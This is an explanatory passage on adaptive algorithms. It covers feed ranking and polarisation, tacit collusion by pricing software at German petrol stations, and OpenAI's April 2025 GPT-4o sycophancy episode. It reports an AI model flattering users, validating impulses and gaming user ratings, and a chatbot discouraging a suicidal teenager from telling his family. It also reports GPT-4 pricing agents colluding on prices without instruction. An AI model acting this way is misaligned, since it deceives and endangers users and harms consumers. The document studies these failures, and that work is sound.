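*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that small or mixed effects on individual readers do not rule out serious effects on what people post, like those Facebook's researchers described after the 2018 ranking change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the experiment by Guess and colleagues.

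Nobody knows how large the difference is. The tecunningham post offers a guess that the total effect of social media on polarisation is 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure, because they covered one person at a time, for a few weeks, on one site. An experimental effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, or roughly a quarter to a half of the growth in American polarisation over 40 years. But the same post gives reasons to doubt that social media was the main cause: polarisation began earlier and has not risen everywhere, as Facebook's spokespeople also point out, and in America it rose fastest between 1996 and 2012 among groups that made little use of the internet.

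Only the company that runs a large site could measure the full effect of its feed algorithm, by changing the feed for whole cities or countries. A browser extension reaches just a few thousand volunteers, on their desktop computers.

### What the results mean for the design of feeds

If the algorithm's influence lasts because users follow accounts it recommends, the feed that new users see first matters more than a setting that turns the algorithm off, which they may not find for years. A company could start new users on a chronological feed, or let users review the accounts they followed after a recommendation. None of the four studies tested either idea.

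A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so it is not neutral. On X it showed more news and fewer activists than the algorithm did, but on Facebook it showed more untrustworthy content. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. Three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had been on the default setting, so a company's choice of default probably affects more people than the option to change it.

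Ranking hostile posts lower is a more targeted change, and companies seem to lose little from it. With the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly more bad experiences on the sites. Someone has to decide which posts count as hostile. One of Piccardi's co-authors told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts from the feed.

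Bagchi and colleagues suggest that it might have been better for Facebook to keep its emergency ranking after the election. Meta withdrew it, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

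## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists used computer simulations to forecast an effect of adaptive pricing software before anyone had measured it in a real market. The simulated programs learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable, and they ended up charging more than competing sellers normally would, although nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Researchers could later check the forecast at German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public monitoring unit. With this data, they could study almost the whole market without leaked documents, browser extensions or the companies' help.

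### How two programs can learn not to compete

The best-known simulation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each simulated seller had a program that chose a price, observed its profit and its rivals' prices, and chose again, over a very large number of rounds. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that needs no neural network. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation (here, the latest prices) and a price it could charge next. The entry estimates how much profit that choice will bring from now on. After each round the program corrects the entry it has just used:

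new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next situation)

The number a sets how quickly the program revises its estimates, and d sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry. Otherwise it tries another price at random, which it does often at the beginning and rarely later.

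Suppose two petrol stations on the same road together sell 10,000 litres a day. Each can charge 6 or 9 cents a litre above cost. If they charge the same price, they split the sales evenly. Otherwise, the cheaper station sells 8,000 litres and the other sells 2,000. The table shows one station's daily profit.

| | Rival charges 9 cents | Rival charges 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Station charges 9 cents** | €450 | €180 |
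| **Station charges 6 cents** | €480 | €300 |

A station earns more that day by charging the lower price, whatever its rival does. Two managers who considered only that day's earnings would each charge 6 cents and earn €300, which is the competitive outcome.

Suppose that after much trial and error both programs have arrived at the same rule: charge 9 cents if the two stations charged the same yesterday, and 6 cents if they didn't. If one program cuts its price to 6 cents for a day, its station earns €480 instead of €450. The next day both stations charge 6 cents and earn €300 each, and the day after that they return to 9. The station gains €30 on the first day and loses €150 on the second. With d at 0.95, the table entry for staying at 9 cents settles at €9,000 and the entry for cutting at about €8,888, so the program keeps charging 9 cents.

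Calvano and colleagues gave their programs more prices to choose from and found a similar pattern. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. This response makes a price cut unprofitable, so the threat of a short price war keeps prices high.

Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. It is hard to address under competition law, which mainly forbids agreements between rivals. The programs had exchanged no messages, and their designers had rewarded them only for profit. Each program was also learning from a market that the other kept changing, which is a harder case than the single retrained model studied in most of the theory of performative prediction.

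### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Few economists assumed that real sellers' software would behave like this. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reviewed the debate in a draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* and found no consensus among theorists and no evidence from an actual market. Legal scholars were generally more certain than economists that pricing algorithms could lead to collusion.

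Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019) showed that better demand prediction can make collusion possible in some markets but break it up in others, because it also shows a seller when undercutting a rival would be most profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) found that how much prices rose depended on how sophisticated the algorithm's design was. Other work suggested that high prices might have causes other than collusion. In a model by Brown and MacKay (2020), prices can rise once firms compete by choosing algorithms rather than individual prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) found high prices when pricing programs made similar mistakes at the same time.

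Time was a more practical problem, because the programs in the simulations typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise. A petrol station that changes its price 22 times a day would take about 62 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A supplier could shorten this by training the software in a simulated market or by pooling data from many stations, but the setup would then differ from the one Calvano and colleagues tested.

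### The fuel monitoring unit

Germany set up the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels in 2013 because its regulators were already worried about tacit collusion and high prices at the pump. The unit is part of the Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority. According to the federal government's guide *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, the unit collects prices from about 15,000 stations, which must report any change within five minutes. Price-comparison apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers.

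The unit was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol. It also created a record of nearly every price in a market worth studying, since six companies account for 84% of sales. But stations can also see their rivals' reported prices, and a punishment strategy depends on detecting price cuts quickly. The number of price changes kept growing, and Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that after 2013 the daily pattern went from one cycle of rising and falling prices to seven or eight.

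The unit's records don't show how a station sets its prices. Trade publications reported that advanced pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. Suppliers advertised that their software would react "rapidly, continuously and intelligently" to market conditions, and they kept its workings secret. The software is therefore a black box in the second sense, and outsiders can't tell whether it uses deep learning or how often it retrains, if at all.

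### Working out who had the software

Assad and colleagues looked for signs of the software in stations' prices from January 2016 to December 2018. They reasoned that the software would affect how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price.

For each measure at each station, a statistical test compared the station's behaviour before and after each week, and the week with the sharpest difference was the best candidate for a break. For example, a station might have changed its price five times a day until the second week of June 2017 and nine times a day from then on. A single break could have many causes, including a new manager, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures had their sharpest breaks within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations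 met this condition, and most of the breaks fell in the middle of 2017, when the software was reportedly coming onto the market.

The timing supports the method, but the method must have misclassified some stations. If the mistakes were random, they would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike and hide part of any effect.

Adopters' and non-adopters' profits could still differ for reasons other than the software. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also run the station better, or a station might buy it because a competitor had just closed. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that influences whether a station adopts the software but has no other connection to its profits. Their instrument was adoption by the station's brand. Headquarters can subsidise the software and train staff to use it, and it decides this for hundreds of stations at once, not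 in response to one manager's talent or one street's traffic. No brand had announced its decision, so they measured a brand's adoption by the share of its stations that showed the breaks.

The calculation then attributes to the software only the differences in profit that follow the brand's choice. This method fails if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as its loyalty scheme or its general pricing policy. As a check, Assad and colleagues used the quality of local broadband as the instrument instead, since most of the software runs over the internet. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

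### Margins rose where every rival had adopted

The main outcome was the margin, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price. Adoption raised it by an average of 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. The most informative part of the result is how the effect depended on who else was selling petrol in the same postcode area.

| Stations in the area | Which ones adopted | Change in average margin, cents a litre |
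|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No significant change |
| Two or more | The station measured | +0.9 |
| Two | One of them | None |
| Two | Both | +3.2 |

Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, and their highest prices fell. They should have gained too if the software had simply helped stations to predict demand or follow wholesale costs. In areas with two stations, the stations gained only if both had the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them.

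The 3.2 cents correspond to a rise of about 38%, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. An earlier draft gave 28%, and the published abstract, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) in the *Journal of Political Economy*, gives no percentage, so the size of the rise is less well established than the pattern. The abstract also reports the pattern in areas with three stations, where margins again rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

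Two further findings resemble the simulation results. Where two stations adopted the software, margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both had it. By then, each station had also become more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but its response to price rises hadn't changed. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

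This is the most natural reading, but the evidence that the software learned is indirect. At the pace of the simulations, learning would take far longer than a year, though commercial software may be faster. People may have done the learning instead, if managers or suppliers spent the year adjusting the settings and noticed that matching every cut kept prices up. The price data would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require access to the software's settings and update history, which the companies hold.

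Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands they mention. A station can raise its margin by responding quickly to a neighbour's prices without any agreement. Assad and colleagues warn that authorities that pursue cartels one at a time may overlook arrangements that keep prices high without a conspiracy.

### Sellers with neural networks and language models

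Q-learning tables are primitive by current standards, so researchers have repeated the simulations with newer models. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) replaced the tables with neural networks. Prices still rose above the competitive level in some of the simulated markets, but there was less collusion than with the tables, and the result depended on the training method.

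Language models can set prices without the long period of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulation. In each round it read the past prices and profits, wrote down its plans and set the next price. The firms soon charged more than the competitive price, although their instructions contained nothing about colluding. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, so a firm could raise its own prices and its rival's with a phrase that a competition lawyer would be unlikely to question.

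Most of these experiments test a model against copies of itself, but real competitors differ. In the example with two stations, cutting the price is more profitable if €480 today and d × €300 tomorrow are worth more than €450 today and d × €450 tomorrow, which is true when d is below 0.2. A station whose program gives tomorrow's profit so little weight will undercut the other, however patient the other's program is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency among language-model sellers. Sellers that differed in patience or in the data available to them kept prices closer to the competitive level than identical sellers did.

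That fits the German finding that a station gained nothing from adopting the software when its only competitor had not. The risk therefore depends on how many competitors buy their software from the same supplier or build it on the same language model. Neither the monitoring unit nor any other public source records that.

### A rule made for another reason

In 2026 Germany restricted how petrol stations change their prices. It did so because fuel prices jumped after the Iran war began on 28 February, not because of this research. When the federal government introduced its bill in parliament, it pointed out that petrol prices had risen by 14% in Germany and by 8% on average in the EU, and diesel prices by 23% in Germany and 17% in the EU. It complained that the oil companies had no convincing explanation.

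The law took effect on 1 April. A station may raise its prices for petrol and diesel only once a day, at noon, but may lower them at any time. Stations that break the rule can be fined up to €100,000. The governing parties gave their reasons for the law in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026). At the end of 2025 the average station changed its prices 22 times a day, and 3% of stations did so more than 35 times. Drivers had complained for years that a price they had found in an app was out of date by the time they reached the pump. Austria already had a similar rule.

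According to the bill, the rule should weaken stations' incentive to react almost in real time to the smallest market changes. The bill doesn't mention pricing algorithms, but reacting this way is roughly what the software is for. So the law restricted the software's behaviour without anyone having to prove what it was doing or even who used it.

The bill also contained a forecast that competition would continue and that the package as a whole would dampen prices, although companies might add a safety margin at noon because they could no longer raise prices later in the day. Before the rule began, the price-comparison site benzinpreis.de examined two weeks of price changes at about 14,000 stations. Its *Analyse 12h-Spritpreis-Regel* predicted that stations would most probably raise prices in a single jump of about 31.5 cents at noon, and that the gap between the day's highest and lowest price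 would grow from about 9 cents to more than 28. Under this forecast, drivers who filled up before noon would gain and everyone else would pay more.

Economic theory was inconclusive. Restricting increases makes it harder for stations to raise prices whenever they like, and a simple daily pattern helps drivers wait for the cheap hours. But predictable prices may also make it easier for stations to coordinate. If a station cuts its price at 2 p.m. and a neighbour matches it, the station can't reverse the cut until noon the next day, so it has more reason not to cut. Studies of Austria had found no clear effect on average prices. Austria's system also differs from Germany's in a way that may matter, because it publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, which gives stations a reason to be among them, while Germany publishes all prices.

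### The first two weeks

The monitoring unit's data made a quick evaluation possible. Jung and colleagues, economists in Mannheim and Düsseldorf, compared the two weeks before 1 April with the two weeks after it at about 15,000 stations, and published the results the same month. They calculated the margin as the pump price minus taxes, fees and a three-day average of the international wholesale price at Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp.

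Their method, an interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward, as Zaman and colleagues did with political posts on Facebook. In simplified form:

margin = station's usual level + trend + jump after 1 April + change in trend after 1 April

The estimated jump for petrol was between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on whether the calculation also allowed for weekdays, public holidays or school holidays. With all three included, the margin of error runs from about 3 to 8 cents. Six cents would add €3 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

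The rule did make prices easier to follow. Prices now peaked once a day, at noon, instead of seven or eight times. Petrol was cheapest between about seven in the morning and noon, and most expensive from noon until four. Margins rose about 0.8 cents less at stations of large brands than at small and independent ones. In *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, a summary by ZEW, the Mannheim institute that took part in the study, co-author Justus Haucap suggests that large companies raised their margins less because they are more likely to attract the attention of competition authorities.

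Several things weaken the estimate of six cents:

- The rule began everywhere in Germany on the same day, so no stations were left without it for comparison.
- Good Friday fell on 3 April and Easter Monday on 6 April. The effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled just below 6. Adjusting for holidays helps, but a single Easter gives little to adjust with.
- The war was still moving prices. Diesel margins had swung so widely before the rule that the estimated increase of 2 to 3 cents could be due to chance.
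- The data contain prices, not sales. If drivers moved their purchases to the morning, the margin on the petrol they actually bought rose by less than the estimate suggests.

Jung and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether the increase will last. They also didn't separate stations with pricing software from those without it, so their study doesn't show whether the software contributed to the increase. Someone could try to separate them using Assad and colleagues' method, but a rule that affects how often and when every station changes its prices would make new adopters of the software harder to detect.

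### The government's assessment

The government gave its first assessment in May, in reply to questions from the opposition party Die Linke. The Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026) judged the rule by whether it had made price information reliable, and said it had. The average station now changed its prices 6 or 7 times a day, compared with 20 to 22 before, and every change after the noon increase was a reduction.

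The reply was more cautious about price levels, and its figures don't fully match the six cents. It reported that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped to roughly its late-March level. For petrol, the gap between crude oil and wholesale prices had widened in early April and stayed wide. The reply doesn't specify which wholesale prices it used. If they were German prices, while Jung and colleagues used international ones, both accounts could be right, and some of the extra margin would have gone to refineries and wholesalers instead of petrol stations. The government said the market was too volatile for firm conclusions about the gap between crude oil and pump prices.

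The law requires a separate evaluation, which the economics ministry was to present to parliament in the spring of 2027, after the rule had been in force for a year. The ministry also planned to consult local authorities and other affected groups after six months, mainly about whether noon was the right time.

### From criticism to repeal

Criticism grew before either date. In June the motoring club ADAC found that price jumps were larger than ever, according to ntv's *12-Uhr-Regel treibt Spritpreisdifferenz auf Rekordniveau* (2026). In July the Federal Cartel Office credited the rule with considerably fewer price fluctuations in its announcement *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026). Both can be true, because ADAC looked at the size of the jumps and the office looked at how much prices moved up and down. By September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, was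 discussing the rule's future, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for lower prices had not arrived.

The governing parties want to abolish the rule at the turn of the year, nine months after it began. As of 9 December 2026, it was still in force and parliament had not voted on the change. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Die 12-Uhr-Regel für Tankstellen soll fallen* (2026) reports that the amendment lists complaints from consultations that prices jumped by more than 20 cents at noon on many days, and that only drivers with flexible mornings could benefit from the cheap hours. The forecast by benzinpreis.de correctly predicted an increase but was too high at 31.5 cents, while the original bill gave no figure.

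Enforcement had also become a burden on the states. The bill had assumed that they would need almost no extra staff time, because the monitoring unit would pass on suspected violations automatically. In the first month, fewer than 3% of price changes broke the rule, and well over 90% of those fell within half an hour of noon. But with 15,000 stations and three fuels, the figures in the amendment still imply more than 1.5 million violations since April. VerkehrsRundschau's *Koalition will 12-Uhr-Tankregel wieder abschaffen* gives the states' workload as the reason for the repeal.

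Politicians from the two governing parties gave different reasons for the decision. Sebastian Roloff of the SPD said that the rule had made planning easier for drivers but had led to sharper price swings at noon. Sepp Müller of the CDU/CSU argued that if the rule were combined with the fuel price cap that the coalition wants to introduce in January, stations might raise their prices to the cap every day. ADAC welcomed the planned repeal and said that prices had risen by a few cents when the rule began. The fuel industry's association had criticised the study by Jung and colleagues.

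If parliament agrees, the repeal will come before the one-year evaluation is due. The repeal could in principle provide better evidence than the introduction did, because margins that rose with the rule and fell again without it would be hard to attribute to Easter or the war. However, the price cap is due to start in the same month, and a temporary fuel tax cut of about 17 cents a litre ends in December. Researchers can subtract the tax from the pump price, but they will have much more trouble separating the effects of ending the noon rule from those of the cap, since both changes will affect every station in the country at almost the same time.

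## The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Only OpenAI holds the records of how people use ChatGPT and how each update changes it, so the fullest account of the episode is the company's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published a week after the release. The news article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

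Researchers call this kind of fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval above all else, often by exploiting quirks of the people who judge its answers. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How a thumbs-up became part of the training

GPT-4o is a deep learning model, and ChatGPT is adaptive because OpenAI periodically retrains it, partly on users' feedback. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

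Each update starts from a base model already trained on a very large amount of text. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. The second step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

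The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy.

The company has not published its signals or their weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to open a café that serves soggy cereal. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The rating signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9, because people like encouragement. If w is the share of the weight that goes to ratings,

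score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × rating signal

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. If two adjustments each move a fifth of the weight to ratings, the frank answer still leads 0.70 to 0.58 when each is tested separately. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer leads 0.66 to 0.60. OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

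Lambert, a researcher who specialises in this kind of training, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that its predictions were too easy to push up. He argues that training with several rewards makes the most progress on the simplest one. He also cites a remark by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT's ratings work this way, so the person who thought of the café also decides whether a frank answer deserves a thumbs-up.

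It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI had collected them for years, so the programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that it had apparently not trained on them before. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the episode, mentions ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes the model.

### What the checks before release measured

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

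| Check | What it covered | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | High scores |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users liked it and came back more often |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between employees and the model | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |

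None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it measured the update's success partly by users' ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the update to improve. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were responding to better advice or to more praise.

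The winning version, which employees called HH, also made people more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected. One member said that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong the conversation and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. OpenAI, however, says that the testers worried about tone and style but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule vague unease than a specific fault that the company's own rules forbid.

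OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic because, by his estimate, the company had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all positive, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling.

### Five days in April

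OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The change required no retraining, so it quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version for all users, which took about 24 hours.

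In its first statement the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its later account committed it to several changes in how it approves updates:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B tests look good.
- The checks before release include tests for sycophancy.
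- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

### What took longer to notice

The flattery was visible in a single answer, so users could post screenshots of it within hours. The effects of talking to such a chatbot for weeks were much harder to see, and the rollback did not end them. OpenAI had gone back to a version from March, called GG internally, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Switching versions may take only a day, but each update combines many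 changes, so withdrawing an update can also remove useful improvements.

The first warnings had come in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so nobody was counting the evidence in the company's records.

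The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

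These cases do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. But Raine's conversations about suicide began before HH existed, so the problem was not limited to one faulty update.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Users had changed what the product was for, while safety evaluations still concentrated on malicious users. OpenAI had some reason to expect this change. In 2020 it had supplied the language model for Replika, an app in which people created chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

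### Measuring emotional use

OpenAI had also begun to study the subject before the update. In late 2024 it worked with the MIT Media Lab on two linked studies, an analysis of records of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomised trial.

The first is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by OpenAI employees. The researchers used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. No person read the conversations. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For most of those users, the model almost never detected emotional cues. Among the most emotionally engaged tenth, it detected them regularly, and for a few people it detected them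 in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, or about 109 for each of the nine combinations.

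When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear difference in how often emotional cues appeared. In ordinary use, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, but people who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice mode for it. Usage records alone would have suggested that the voice itself draws people in. The engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but participants did not clearly respond in kind. After allowing for time spent, participants with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those with text, though this advantage faded with heavy use.

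The most widely reported result is less certain. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants largely chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use as well as the reverse. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes only part of this problem. The link was also weak. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

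On average, participants became a little less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised a little less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. It also didn't cover use as heavy as the reporters later described. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user 28 minutes, while some people in crisis had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

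Fang and colleagues dated their paper 25 March 2025, a month before the release of HH. Phang and colleagues had described the mechanism behind the coming failure when they warned of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot exploits human social cues, for instance through sycophancy, to get better ratings from users. They also had working detectors for emotional cues. OpenAI later admitted that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its process for approving updates.

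### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates for the whole service. The table converts them into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The last column gives the share of answers in difficult test conversations that met OpenAI's standards, first for the August version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and then for the October version.

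| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Acceptable answers, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% and 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI points out that the estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. A real rise in the number of crises could then be hard to tell from a small change in the detector.

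The figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that some users of any service with 800 million users will have them, and OpenAI had no comparable counts from before the update. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

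OpenAI changed its models in response to the monitoring. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, trained GPT-5 to push back gently against delusions and encourage contact with other people, and added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Clinicians who compared answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though two clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the August scores do not mean that most ordinary answers were bad.

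These scores measure how well the chatbot's answers met standards that OpenAI wrote, not what happened to users afterwards. In a separate comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

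### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In a November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users had already reported slightly more distress than others at changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality.

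The protests also influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make its models friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version was not connecting with users. A related memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A friendly tone need not be sycophantic, but a company that measures its success by how many people come back has a reason to keep testing how close to sycophancy its models can get.

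OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had several hundred million, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote, the number was several times larger. The 0.1% is also a share of all users, including those on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o.

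Some of the remaining users sent thousands of messages to a podcast that Altman appeared on. Others built their own copies through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs use its models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model stayed available there. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users would grieve for it as they would for a friend. OpenAI had withdrawn HH in one day, but removing GPT-4o took six months from the first attempt because people had come to rely on it by then.

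### Lawsuits and demands for records

Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in November 2025. A year later, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 suits against the company were being heard together in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* explains that the families still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

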